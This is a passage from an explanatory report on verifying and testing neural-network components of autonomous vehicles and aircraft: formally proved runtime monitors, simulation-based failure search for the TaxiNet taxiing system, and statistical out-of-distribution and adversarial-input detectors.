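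### Comparing the car with the model

A proof like this is about equations that a real car may not obey. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) gives the example of a file containing a proof about a bouncing ball, which would not make any car safer if it were renamed "car."

ModelPlex, a tool within KeYmaera X, addresses this by turning the proved model into conditions that a computer can check while the vehicle is moving. One of these conditions applies to each new command. In the stopping example, it always allows braking, and it allows holding the speed only if d > vT + v²/(2b). The check uses only the command and the current measurements, so it doesn't depend on how the controller works internally. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) later applied the technique to a neural network driving on a highway.

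The other condition applies to the motion. ModelPlex works out which new measurements the equations allow, given the previous ones and the command. If the car in the example brakes from 10 metres per second, its speed should be 9.5 after a tenth of a second. On ice, where b might be only 1, the speed would be 9.9. The monitor would detect the difference and report that the car no longer matches the model.

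It would do so too late. The car needs 50 metres to stop on the ice and has 11, so it hits the obstacle at almost 9 metres per second. The monitor can't detect the ice before the car brakes, because a car holding its speed moves the same way on ice as on asphalt. Bohrer and colleagues use braking as the fallback when the motion fails the check, but acknowledge that their strong guarantee no longer applies then.

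### From a straight line to a path

*Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) had already proved control rules safe for robots that steer around fixed and moving obstacles. Some of its claims about moving obstacles are weaker, because a robot can't stop others from driving into it. Passive safety, for example, requires only that the robot is standing still if a collision happens.

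In work partly funded by HRL's contract, Bohrer and colleagues studied a vehicle that follows waypoints, a series of target positions joined by straight lines and arcs, with a speed limit at each one. They left out obstacles because proofs about collisions often need restrictive assumptions about how many obstacles there are and how they move. Avoiding collisions therefore depends on whether the planner puts the waypoints in safe places.

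On a straight path, a vehicle may accelerate at a only if the distance to the waypoint is at least

vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² - u²)/(2b) + ε,

where u is the speed limit at the waypoint and ε is the tolerance for missing it. (The vehicle may also accelerate if it would stay below the limit anyway.) With a, u and ε at zero, this is the stopping distance from the first example. On curves, the formula multiplies everything except the final ε by a factor between 1 and 4, because the inner side of a bend is shorter than the outer side.

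The safety proof took 279 manual interactions with KeYmaera X, and the software filled in 53,883 steps. A second proof, that the vehicle can always reach its waypoint, took 589 interactions. This proof rules out a controller that is safe only because the vehicle never moves. Another tool, VeriPhy, extended the safety guarantee to the monitor's machine code.

The team tested the monitors in AirSim, a driving simulator, with a tolerance of 1 metre. The controllers were conventional and used no neural networks. The table shows the results for the controller with the lowest overall failure rate.

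| Course | Average speed (m/s) | Commands that failed the check | Motion that failed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 6.3 | 0.1% | 8.2% |
| Tight turns | 4.0 | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Wide, fast curves | 29.5 | 0.2% | 66% |

Bohrer and colleagues reported no safety violations. They concluded that the guarantees apply most of the time, which is true only of the two slower courses. On the fast course, the simulated car was outside the model for about two thirds of the checks, so the proof does not account for the safety of most of that drive. On the slower courses, human drivers failed the motion check more often than the controller did, at 41% and 21%, which suggests that ordinary driving can easily fall outside such a simple model.

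### Training a network to drive the MRZR

HRL's project was called the Expressive Assurance Case Toolkit, or ExACT. HigherGov lists the contract at $9.96 million when DARPA awarded it and up to $12.6 million after later changes. HRL and Carnegie Mellon wanted to replace the path-following software on the Army's Polaris MRZR with a neural network. That software was a pure pursuit controller, which steers towards a point some way ahead on the path. Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues write in *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* that the controller was usually limited to fairly low speeds and did not always follow complex paths accurately.

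Their waypoints specify a heading as well as a position and a speed limit, which made the proof much harder. With the usual coordinates for position and velocity, the formulas were so large that attempts to simplify them in Mathematica ran for hours. The team solved this by describing the vehicle with the centres of the two tightest circles it can drive, which lie to its left and right at a distance equal to the minimum turning radius. If both centres are close to where they should be at the waypoint, the vehicle has roughly the right position and heading.

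With these coordinates, the team could define safe states as simple regions for the two points and prove two theorems in KeYmaera X. The first is that a safe command keeps the vehicle in a safe state. The second is that in every safe state, unless the vehicle has already arrived, there is a safe command it can follow for some length of time. The theorem sets no minimum for that time, because the model allows the controller to react at any moment, which a real computer can't do. The model also treats the vehicle as a single point on flat ground whose steering responds instantly.

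The proof took several months of work and was at least four times as large as the one by Bohrer and colleagues. It also helped with training, because the distance of the two points from their targets became the main part of the network's reward.

In a simple simulator, an early network reached more than 99% of randomly chosen waypoints that met the proof's conditions. It did less well on the real MRZR, which responded more slowly and less accurately than the simulated one. The vehicle's planner also produced many waypoints that were unsafe under the proof's original definition. Kopylov and colleagues relaxed the definition, proved the new version and retrained the network on a more accurate model of the MRZR.

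The Army team's feedback on the new network was mostly favourable. The team said the network kept closer to the planned path than the old controller and was faster and more consistent, but sometimes accelerated too hard and didn't feel sufficiently in control at high speed. They described the old controller as "robotic" and the network as "like a student driver". Kopylov and colleagues call these reports anecdotal and give no measured deviations from the path.

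In this work, the team transferred the network to the real vehicle but not the safety monitor. The monitor had worked in the simple simulator, whose physics was close to the model in the proof, but the real MRZR behaved too differently from that model. Kopylov and colleagues write that the monitor is "not yet applicable to the real vehicle". The successful drives are therefore evidence about the network and its training, but not about the proved monitor. The team hoped to prove similar theorems for models that include several wheels, friction, delays and uneven ground, but thought this unlikely to be feasible with its largely manual method.

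### Sorting lidar points into ground and obstacles

DARPA described an MRZR demonstration from the first phase of the program. HRL first used its tools to look for situations in which a learned component might misbehave, then confirmed in simulation that these situations led to unsafe behaviour. When the real vehicle drove its planned path, a neural network helped find obstacles by sorting lidar points into "ground" and "non-ground".

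HRL's patent application, *Neural Network Architecture For Small Lidar Processing Networks For Slope Estimation* (Serrano, Warren and Nogin, 2021), describes a version of the network called ThetaNet, which takes a lidar point and its nearest neighbours, six points in all. Conventional software converts their positions into angles and distances from the central point and sorts the points by distance. The network then estimates how far the surface at that point tilts from horizontal. If the tilt is below a chosen threshold, the point counts as ground.

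Doing part of the work in advance kept ThetaNet small, at about 10,000 parameters, compared with 3.5 million for PCPNet, an earlier network that needs 500 points. HRL wanted a small network partly because large ones were too hard to verify. It trained ThetaNet entirely in simulation, then ran it on a remote-controlled car and on the MRZR, which had different lidar sensors.

The task is also better suited to verification than pedestrian recognition is, because the right answer can be calculated from geometry. For example, an engineer could require an estimate between 8 and 12 degrees for any six points within 2 centimetres of a plane tilted by 10 degrees. *Assured Point Cloud Perception* uses network verification to prove correctness properties of such estimates. Its guarantees cover every patch of points in a set with positive volume, so they are much broader than the VGG16 proof, which covered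 only images on one line.

It is less clear what HRL proved about the network on the MRZR. DARPA reported only that the approach "is verified to satisfy mathematical correctness properties", and Serrano and colleagues mention successful verification of "properties" without listing them. Neither source gives the range of inputs the verification covered or the error it permitted, so these reports don't support a specific claim about the vehicle's perception.

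DARPA also reported "significant performance improvements over a baseline system" but didn't identify the baseline or say how large the improvements were. The pure pursuit controller was the baseline for steering, not for lidar. The lidar baseline may have been PCPNet, but Serrano and colleagues call ThetaNet's performance on this task "comparable" to PCPNet's, so the improvement would then have to be in something like speed or computing power. They published the network's size and number of input points, but no error rate. DARPA gave no figures for the number of runs, the vehicle's speed or how close it came to obstacles.

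Even a perfect estimate of tilt would not show whether a point belongs to an obstacle. The top of a crate is as flat as a road, so the network could measure its tilt correctly and still classify it as ground. Other software has to group the points into objects and give their positions to the planner.

### When the obstacle is in the wrong place

The stopping proof assumes that d is correct, and the monitors use the same d. Suppose the perception software places the obstacle 3 metres too far away. The car starts braking when the reported distance is 11 metres, but the true distance is 8. It needs 10 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second.

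Neither monitor would detect the error before the crash. The command to hold speed would pass because the reported distance was long enough, and the motion would pass because that distance shrank at exactly the rate the equations predict.

If engineers know that the reported distance is never more than 3 metres too long, they can subtract 3 metres and prove the rule again. Kopylov and colleagues cite earlier work that adds sensor errors to such models, but their own theorems don't include those errors. Bohrer and colleagues' formal guarantees also assume perfect sensing. A limit on the distance error would not help if the software missed an obstacle altogether. If the lidar network classes all the points on a rock as ground, the planner may put a waypoint beyond the rock, and a controller that follows the path perfectly will drive into it.

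## Searching for failures in simulation: the TaxiNet study

The proofs about the Army vehicle assume that its software knows where things are. When a neural network estimates positions from camera images, nobody can say in advance how large its errors might be. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues at Berkeley and Boeing therefore looked for such a network's failures directly. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes how they ran the network thousands of times in a flight simulator, worked out which conditions made the aircraft stray from the runway centreline, and trained better networks.

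### From a wing camera to a steering angle

For the Assured Autonomy program, Boeing developed TaxiNet, an experimental system that taxis an aircraft along a runway. A neural network takes each image from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates the aircraft's cross-track error (its sideways distance from the centreline) and heading error (the angle between its heading and the centreline). A hand-coded controller turns these estimates into a steering angle.

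Descriptions of the network differ, probably because there were several versions. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) describes one with 24 layers that takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes one with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. On 11,108 images from Boeing, the 24-layer version was wrong by 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on average.

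Those averages don't tell us how well the aircraft follows the line. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, use a simple steering rule for a simulated Cessna. If the network estimates a cross-track error of p metres and a heading error of θ degrees, the steering angle in degrees is

-0.74p - 0.44θ.

If the errors are random, the aircraft steers slightly too far left at one moment and too far right at the next, and much of the effect cancels out. If the network instead always overestimates θ by 7.9 degrees, the average size of the error is the same, but the aircraft settles away from the centreline, where the formula gives zero. With a true heading error of zero, that happens at p = -0.44 × 7.9 / 0.74, or 4.7 metres to one side.

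### Describing a runway scene as a program

VerifAI, Berkeley's testing toolkit, looks for failures by varying things like the time of day and the aircraft's position, and the simulator draws the resulting images. Another way is to change an image's pixels directly, but a TaxiNet image contains 216,000 numbers, and most changes to them produce pictures that no camera would take.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, in which a simulated car had to steer around traffic cones and a broken-down vehicle. The VerifAI tool varied the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. When the vehicle behind the cones was orange, the car's neural network couldn't detect the cones, so the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Dreossi and colleagues set the requirement for the car as a whole, which had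 to keep a minimum distance from the cones, so they didn't need a separate one for the network's output.

Engineers describe the scenes in Scenic, a programming language in which a value can be a range or a probability distribution. For example, the line

ego = Plane at (-8, 8) @ (0, 2000)

puts the aircraft at a random point up to 8 metres to either side of the centreline and up to 2,000 metres along the runway. Every time VerifAI samples the program, it gets a different scene. The program for TaxiNet had six parameters.

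| Parameter | How the program chose it |
|---|---|
| Time of day | Any time from 6 am to 6 pm |
| Rain | None in two thirds of scenes; otherwise an intensity of 25 to 100% |
| Clouds | Any of six types in dry scenes; only types that can bring rain in wet ones |
| Distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 metres |
| Sideways position | Up to 8 metres left or right of the centreline |
| Heading | Up to 30 degrees off the centreline |

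The team had also included tyre marks on the runway but dropped them because they had almost no effect.

### Scoring a run

Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline at all times. An aircraft that starts 8 metres away can't meet this requirement, so the Berkeley team gave it 10 seconds to get there. In metric temporal logic, a notation for requirements about timing, the relaxed version is

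◇[0,10] □ (|CTE| ≤ 1.5),

where CTE is the cross-track error in metres. The diamond means "at some moment in the next 10 seconds", and the square means "from then on". In words, the aircraft must come within 1.5 metres of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there until the run ends.

VerifAI also calculates how close each run came to breaking the requirement. This score is called the robustness of the formula. Waiting longer leaves fewer moments to check, so it is always most favourable to start checking at second 10. Each run lasted 30 seconds, so the score is

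ρ = 1.5 - (largest |CTE| between seconds 10 and 30).

An aircraft whose largest deviation in those 20 seconds is 1.2 metres scores 0.3 and passes, while one that strays by 4 metres scores -2.5 and fails.

The score can steer the search much better than a plain pass or fail can. In cross-entropy sampling, for example, VerifAI simulates a batch of runs using the probabilities in the Scenic program, then raises the probability of conditions like those in the lowest-scoring runs. Suppose the runway has ten sections, each with a 10% chance of being the starting point, and most of the worst runs began in the eighth. More runs in the next batch will start there, and after several batches the sampler mostly produces failures. Other methods, such as random sampling and the Halton sequence, ignore the score. The Halton sequence spreads its points over the range more evenly than random sampling does.

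### What went wrong on the runway

Boeing gave Berkeley the network without saying which images it was trained on, so the Berkeley team couldn't aim its tests at known gaps in those images. After drawing its first conclusions, the team found out the training settings, trained its own copy and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from the repeated experiments.

The first search used random sampling, and failures were so common that it didn't need to be guided towards them. In more than 4,000 runs, the aircraft met the requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway entirely in 9.1%. These figures depend on the Scenic program. A real aircraft would seldom start 8 metres from the centreline, pointing 30 degrees away from it, so 55.2% isn't an estimate of how often TaxiNet would succeed at an airport.

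Fremont and colleagues plotted the scores against each parameter to find the causes. TaxiNet consistently did badly in the early morning, which they attributed to dim light. It also failed when the aircraft started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway. The score there fell to around -30, meaning the aircraft ended up more than 30 metres from the centreline. The airport map showed another runway crossing at about 1,450 metres, where the centreline and edge markings disappeared in the simulated images.

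The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm the reverse was true. The afternoon images were bright and sharp, so poor light couldn't be the problem. The team noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon, and that clouds made it much fainter. To test this explanation, they fixed the aircraft's starting position, removed the clouds and varied only the time of day, once with shadows and once without. The score fluctuated strongly in the afternoon with shadows, and the fluctuations vanished when shadows were removed. Only the shadows differed between the two tests, so this is much better evidence than the plots alone.

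The team also repeated the failed runs with the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. All of them met the requirement, which showed that the failures came from errors in the estimates rather than from the controller. A different controller might have handled some of those errors, for instance by averaging estimates over several images, but the experiment didn't test that.

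### Retraining the network

The team trained the first new network on images of scenes sampled from the same Scenic program, with one image per scene. The training set was the same size as the original, and the training settings were identical. They trained a second network on scenes selected with the Halton sequence.

Both were far better than the original and no longer depended on time of day and clouds, but neither could handle the runway intersection. For a third network, the team raised the share of images taken around the intersection, between 1,200 and 1,600 metres, from 20% to 50%, and the share from the first 400 metres, another weak spot, from 20% to 35%.

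| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| New set, random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, more from the intersection and runway start | 86% | 0.5% |

The targeted network rarely left the runway at the intersection, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline there. On the rest of the runway, it did worse than the other two new networks. The overall figure of 86% does not show this trade-off. With about 4,000 runs per network, the difference between 0.6% and 0.5% would be only four runs.

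Training the network on more images of situations it handled badly could even make the system worse. The team took the network trained on random scenes, which had an 82% success rate, and continued its training with 20% more images. When the extra images were ordinary, the success rate rose to 85%. It stayed at 82% when they came from conditions the search had linked to failures, and fell to 73% when they all showed the area around the intersection. Engineers therefore have to repeat the whole evaluation after each repair, including tests in conditions the system handled well before.

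The comparison with the original network also somewhat favors the new ones, because their training images and test runs came from the same Scenic program and the same runway, while the original was trained on a separately assembled set of images. The results show that training on the test conditions helps a great deal, but not how the new networks would perform at another airport. Fremont and colleagues called a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system" and noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype not meant for deployment.

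After the first retraining, cross-entropy sampling was used to steer the search. Over about 1,200 runs with the network trained on random scenes, it raised the probability of a start between 1,400 and 1,600 metres from 10% to about 79%. This concentrated the runs around the intersection, although nobody had specified its location.

### New test images from a learned space

VerifAI needs a simulator, but the University of Minnesota, working with Collins Aerospace, developed a method that needs only a set of labelled images. The method relies on the idea that real images lie close to a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the images have pixels. For example, there are 256^784 possible grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, and nearly all of them look like noise. Pictures of handwritten digits make up a tiny part of that space, and a few features, such as stroke thickness, may describe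 most of the differences between them.

In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) learn this surface with a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers (32 for digits), and the decoder rebuilds the image from the list. After training, the team uses only the decoder, which turns 32 random numbers and a label such as "7" into a new picture of a seven. If the classifier under test gives any other answer, the picture is a possible failure, and a person checks whether it really shows a seven.

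The team compared random sampling with a search that favoured images the classifier was uncertain about. Each method ran until it had 1,000 possible failures.

| Images | Method | Images generated | Time | Valid failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random | 300,256 | 5 min 42 s | 663 |
| Digits | Steered | 3,324 | 17 min 50 s | 310 |
| Clothing | Random | 12,128 | 6 min 57 s | 687 |
| Clothing | Steered | 3,617 | 23 min 13 s | 542 |

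For digit images, random sampling found about 116 valid failures a minute, while the steered search found 17. Random sampling was faster because checking an image with a small classifier takes almost no time, whereas measuring the classifier's uncertainty takes much longer. The steered search also produced more images that a person had to reject. With TaxiNet, every test is a 30-second run in a flight simulator, so avoiding wasted tests is more worthwhile.

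The Minnesota team tried its method on TaxiNet too. It changed the network's output to five positions, from far left to far right, and trained a decoder on runway images. But the decoder couldn't reliably produce realistic pictures, and the team reported no failures for TaxiNet. The method also tests images one at a time, so it can't show whether the aircraft would leave the centreline.

### How much a search can miss

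*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) shows how misleading a series of good runs can be, using a small taxiing network in the same flight simulator. In 400 random runs under four types of cloud, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centreline after 20 seconds. A search algorithm then brightened or darkened the pixels slightly once a second, using Stanford's Marabou to find the most harmful changes. When each pixel could change by up to 2.8% of the brightness range, 26 altered images in a row took the aircraft more than 10 metres off the line. Random changes never pushed it more than 5 metres off, even with a limit of 3.5%.

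The aircraft was easiest to mislead when it crossed the centreline in a gap between two painted dashes, so the search found a real weakness. But a real camera would be very unlikely to produce 26 such images in a row. Fremont and colleagues preferred to vary weather and position, partly because the failures they found this way could easily happen at an airport.

Chakraborty and Bansal used a grid to cover the starting positions more evenly. They had the simulator draw an image for each of about a million combinations of position and heading, then worked backwards from the runway's edges to find every starting point from which the aircraft would reach them. Many failures began close to an edge with the nose pointing away from the centre, so little of the runway was in view. They argue that ordinary simulation takes too long to find rare failures like these. But each grid covers only one time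 of day and one kind of weather, and it doesn't include the positions between its points.

If n independent random runs all succeed, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 4,000 successes, the limit is 0.075%, or one run in about 1,300. Lowering it to one in a million would take 3 million runs, which at 30 seconds each is nearly three years on one simulator in real time. The limit applies only to scenes drawn with the same probabilities as the tests. It doesn't apply to a steered search, which changes those probabilities as it runs. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that VerifAI can find counterexamples but can't give guarantees. Researchers have since tried to prove versions of TaxiNet safe, in papers from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) to *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback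 Systems* (2026).

Code coverage can't show how much of the range of possible images a set of tests has covered for a neural network, and the share of the network's units that the tests activate reveals very little. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) reports that images of a single digit activated 73.4% of the units, while images of all ten digits activated 73.5%. It proposes dividing each of the decoder's input numbers into three ranges and counting the combinations that the tests reach. Images of a single digit covered 14 to 30% of these combinations, and images of all ten covered 84%. That experiment used eight input numbers, which give 6,561 combinations, but 32 would give almost two quadrillion.

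### From the simulator to a test track

All of these results also depend on how closely the simulator resembles the world. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020), which the program also helped to fund, checked this with a real car, a Lincoln running the Apollo self-driving software. The researchers built a detailed digital copy of a California test track and used Scenic and VerifAI to simulate a pedestrian who hesitates while crossing the road. They counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2% of the 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The program later tried camera-guided taxiing on a real aircraft.

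The team then picked seven cases and repeated them on the track with a dummy, for a total of 23 runs. Of the eight runs of cases that had been unsafe in simulation, five were unsafe on the track, including one collision. Of the 15 runs of cases that had been safe in simulation, 14 were safe on the track. The simulator was therefore a good guide to which cases were worth testing on the track, which is valuable because setting up the track took about eight people half a day.

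The simulator was much less reliable about distances. In one case, the simulated car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian, but the real one came within 1.94 metres. In another, five runs that were supposed to be identical gave minimum distances from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. The team concluded that the simulator wasn't accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car. Recorded driving data may offer another check. *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* (2025) presents a method for testing whether labelled sensor recordings match a Scenic program, which could show whether a simulated situation has also occurred on the road.

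### Scenic and VerifAI in 2025 and 2026

Both tools are still in use. *VAST* (2026), a set of tools for testing the Autoware driving software, uses Scenic because Scenic can generate many scenes from one description. For *ScenicRules* (2026), Chang, Beyazit and colleagues wrote 200 Scenic programs for common traffic situations and 27 for near-accidents. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash turn collision reports from California into the near-accident programs, most of which needed only small corrections.

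Chang and colleagues used VerifAI to test two simulated drivers, one following fixed rules and one trained by reinforcement learning, with 30 runs per program. Depending on the driver and type of situation, 77 to 99% of runs broke at least one rule. These figures include minor failures, such as not keeping to the middle of the lane, so the researchers ranked the rules by seriousness, with collisions at the top. Their ranking agreed with people's preferences between pairs of driving paths about 81% of the time.

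*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) addresses the lack of guarantees by combining simulation with proof. Engineers divide a vehicle into parts, state what each part must do and under which conditions, and support each statement with a proof, a series of tests or an assumption. The software then calculates a lower limit on the probability that the whole vehicle meets its requirement. The paper demonstrates this on an emergency braking system that uses the middle of three distance readings, taken by radar, a laser and a camera. If the radar and the laser are both accurate to within a metre, the middle reading is too, whatever the camera reports. This argument covered 35% of the simulated conditions, so all the simulation time could go to the rest.

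After eight hours of testing, the team could state with 99.8% confidence that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. Testing the car as a whole for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55%. For a drone flying along a wall, the lower bounds were 99.81% and 99.61%, with 99.9% confidence. The team had spent a long time writing the proofs for the car by hand, but Claude Code wrote the drone proofs in a few minutes, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

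Neither example included a network that processes images. The simulated car's "camera" reported the true distance plus a small random error, and the accuracy of the radar and laser was assumed. Engineers would have to include a network like TaxiNet among the parts they test, and the simulator would have to draw details such as shadows and missing paint correctly, because the network's errors depend on them.

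## Statistical detectors of unfamiliar inputs

However thoroughly engineers test a vehicle in a simulator, it will eventually meet conditions they didn't cover. Vanderbilt and Pennsylvania therefore developed runtime monitors that estimate whether the evidence gathered beforehand still applies. Vanderbilt's monitors compare each new input, such as a camera image, with the network's training data. If the difference is too large, they treat the input as out-of-distribution and raise an alarm. The vehicle can then switch to a backup controller or ask a person for help.

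A monitor of this type can run without the right answer. A car with only a camera can't compare the braking network's distance estimate with the true distance, but it can measure how much a picture of a downpour differs from pictures of light rain. The method relies on the network making its largest errors on unfamiliar pictures, which is often but not always the case.

### From a strangeness score to a p-value

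*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) adapted a statistical method called inductive conformal anomaly detection. Before the vehicle drives, engineers hold back some of the training images as a calibration set. They score each calibration image with a formula that measures how strange it is compared with the rest of the training images.

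During the drive, software calculates the same score for each new image. The image's p-value is the share of calibration images that are at least as strange:

p = (number of calibration scores ≥ new score) / (number of calibration images).

Suppose there are 2,000 calibration images. If 1,000 of them score at least as high as the new image, p is 0.5 and the new image is ordinary. If only 20 do, p is 0.01, and the new image is stranger than 99% of the calibration images.

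The simplest detector raises an alarm whenever p falls below a limit such as 0.01. If new images are drawn independently from the same source as the calibration images, about 1% will trigger an alarm by chance, whatever scoring formula the engineers choose. At 20 images a second, that is a false alarm about every five seconds, so a usable detector has to combine several p-values.

### Scoring an image within 50 milliseconds

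An obvious way to score a new image is to measure its distance from the most similar training images. In *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2022) timed this nearest-neighbour search on a desktop computer. Comparing one image with 8,160 others took about two seconds, but the camera in their braking system delivered a new image every 50 milliseconds. The vehicle would also have to store all the training images.

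They replaced the search with a neural network that learns from the training images in advance. One version compresses each camera image and rebuilds it with a variational autoencoder, the type of network that Minnesota used to generate test images. Because the autoencoder has learned only from the training images, it usually rebuilds similar ones well, but it may lose details such as heavy rain on the road. The score is the squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x̂:

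score = ‖x - x̂‖².

The other version is a one-class network called deep support vector data description. It learns to map every familiar image to a point close to a fixed centre c. The score of a new image is the squared distance between its point and c. Scoring takes about 2 milliseconds because the network runs only once per image and doesn't reconstruct it.

### Adding up the evidence

To combine p-values, the detector keeps a number M that starts at 1. Each new p-value multiplies M by e·p^(e-1), where e is a fixed number between 0 and 1 (not the mathematical constant 2.718), so

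M = product of e·p^(e-1).

With e = 0.5, each factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies M by 5, one of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and one of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.71. Three frames in a row with p-values of 0.01 therefore raise M from 1 to 125. (A p-value of 0 would make M infinite. Programs can avoid this by including the new image in the count.)

M behaves like the money of a gambler who bets that the images are unfamiliar. For familiar images, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely and the average factor is 1, so the gambler neither wins nor loses on average. Statisticians call such a process a martingale. If the p-values are also independent, the probability that M ever reaches 125 by luck is at most 1 in 125. Cai and Koutsoukos average M over all values of e to avoid choosing one.

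The one-class detector multiplies the factors from only the latest 5 to 20 frames, because using a whole drive would work badly. Neighbouring video frames look alike, so a single odd view could raise M repeatedly. M also tends to shrink during long ordinary stretches, because most factors are below 1. With e = 0.5, a hundred ordinary frames typically reduce it to about 0.000000004, and it would take 12 frames with p-values of 0.01 to bring it back to 1.

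The autoencoder can get several p-values from one image. It compresses the image into a probability distribution, draws 5 to 20 slightly different codes from it, and rebuilds an image from each. The resulting p-values give a value of M for that frame alone. A running total S then collects the evidence from frame to frame:

S = max(0, previous S + log M - δ).

The allowance δ keeps S low while the images are ordinary, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. In one setting, with ten rebuilt images per frame, δ was 6 and τ was 156. If all ten p-values are 0.01 and e is 0.5, the natural logarithm of M is 16.1, so S grows by 10.1 per frame and passes τ after 16 frames, or 0.8 seconds. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

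### Braking in the rain

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car approached a stationary car from about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h. One neural network estimated the distance from camera images, and a second used the estimate to brake, with the goal of stopping 1 to 3 metres short. CARLA's rain setting ranges from 0 to 100, and in this experiment it affected only the camera images, not tyre grip. All training and calibration images had rain settings between 0 and 20.

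In each of the 200 test runs, the rain grew gradually heavier. It stayed below 20 in 108 runs and exceeded 20 in the other 92. In one of those 92, the distance estimate was eventually wrong by almost 11 metres, and the car crashed. Each row of the table gives the ranges for two threshold settings. The delay is the average time between the rain passing 20 and the alarm.

| Detector | False alarms in 108 runs | Missed in 92 runs | Delay | Time per image |
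|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 5 rebuilt images | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.90 to 0.99 s | 19 ms |
| Autoencoder, 10 rebuilt images | 0 | 0 | 0.93 to 0.97 s | 37 ms |
| Autoencoder, 20 rebuilt images | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.88 to 0.92 s | 75 ms |
| One-class network, last 5 frames | 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.76 to 1.04 s | 2 ms |
| One-class network, last 10 frames | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.72 to 0.89 s | 2 ms |
| One-class network, last 20 frames | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.60 to 0.66 s | 2 ms |

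The one-class network usually raised an alarm sooner and always needed much less computing time. Cai and Koutsoukos concluded that both methods can run in real time, but the autoencoder with 20 rebuilt images can't, because it takes 75 milliseconds per image and a new image arrives every 50 milliseconds.

At its initial speed, the car would travel 16 to 28 metres during these delays. Only part of that distance is lost, because a picture with rain at 21 looks almost the same as one with rain at 20, and the network's error at 21 is still small.

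The false-alarm figures come from only 108 ordinary runs of about seven seconds each, or roughly 13 minutes of driving. Although none of these runs produced a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate (3/n) is still about 3% of runs, or 14 false alarms an hour. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for thresholds that gave a short delay and mention no separate runs for this tuning, so the results may somewhat overstate the detector's performance.

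Cai and Koutsoukos's 2022 study added recordings from real roads. A network learned to estimate changes in a car's heading from images of cloudy freeway driving, and the unfamiliar images came from sunny residential streets. The detector raised no false alarms in 50 familiar sequences of 20 seconds each, and it missed at most one of the 50 unfamiliar ones. The average detection delay was 1.4 to 2.3 seconds, partly because the camera took only seven images a second. The results show that the method can work on real images, but the difference was unusually easy to detect because the weather and the type of road changed together.

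### Painted lines and altered pixels

The same detectors also reacted to deliberate attacks. CARLA comes with an end-to-end driving network, trained on 14 hours of human driving, that turns camera images directly into commands for steering, acceleration and braking. Two black lines painted on the road at a bend could make it leave its lane. Cai and Koutsoukos ran 105 simulations with lines in different positions, and their detectors raised an alarm in every one, though only 69 of the attacks caused a crash. Cai and Koutsoukos don't report false alarms for this experiment, so it is unclear how many ordinary drives would also have triggered an alarm.

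In *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression*, Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020) attacked the braking network with the fast gradient sign method, which Vanderbilt had also used in its VGG16 proof. Small changes to the pixels made the network greatly overestimate the distance to the car ahead.

To detect this, they joined the autoencoder to the distance network, so that the estimated distance affects how the autoencoder reconstructs the image. If an attack makes the network estimate a long distance to a nearby car, the autoencoder tends to reconstruct a distant car, and the mismatch with the camera image raises the score. In 100 normal and 100 attacked runs, the detector gave no false alarms and missed no attacks. It detected the attacks after an average delay of 1 to 9 frames, or less than half a second.

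Cai and colleagues left attacks designed to avoid the detector to future work. An attacker who knew how the detector worked could look for changes that mislead both the braking network and the autoencoder. The tests also altered the digital image directly, which an attacker on the roadside usually can't do.

### Changes that are harder to detect

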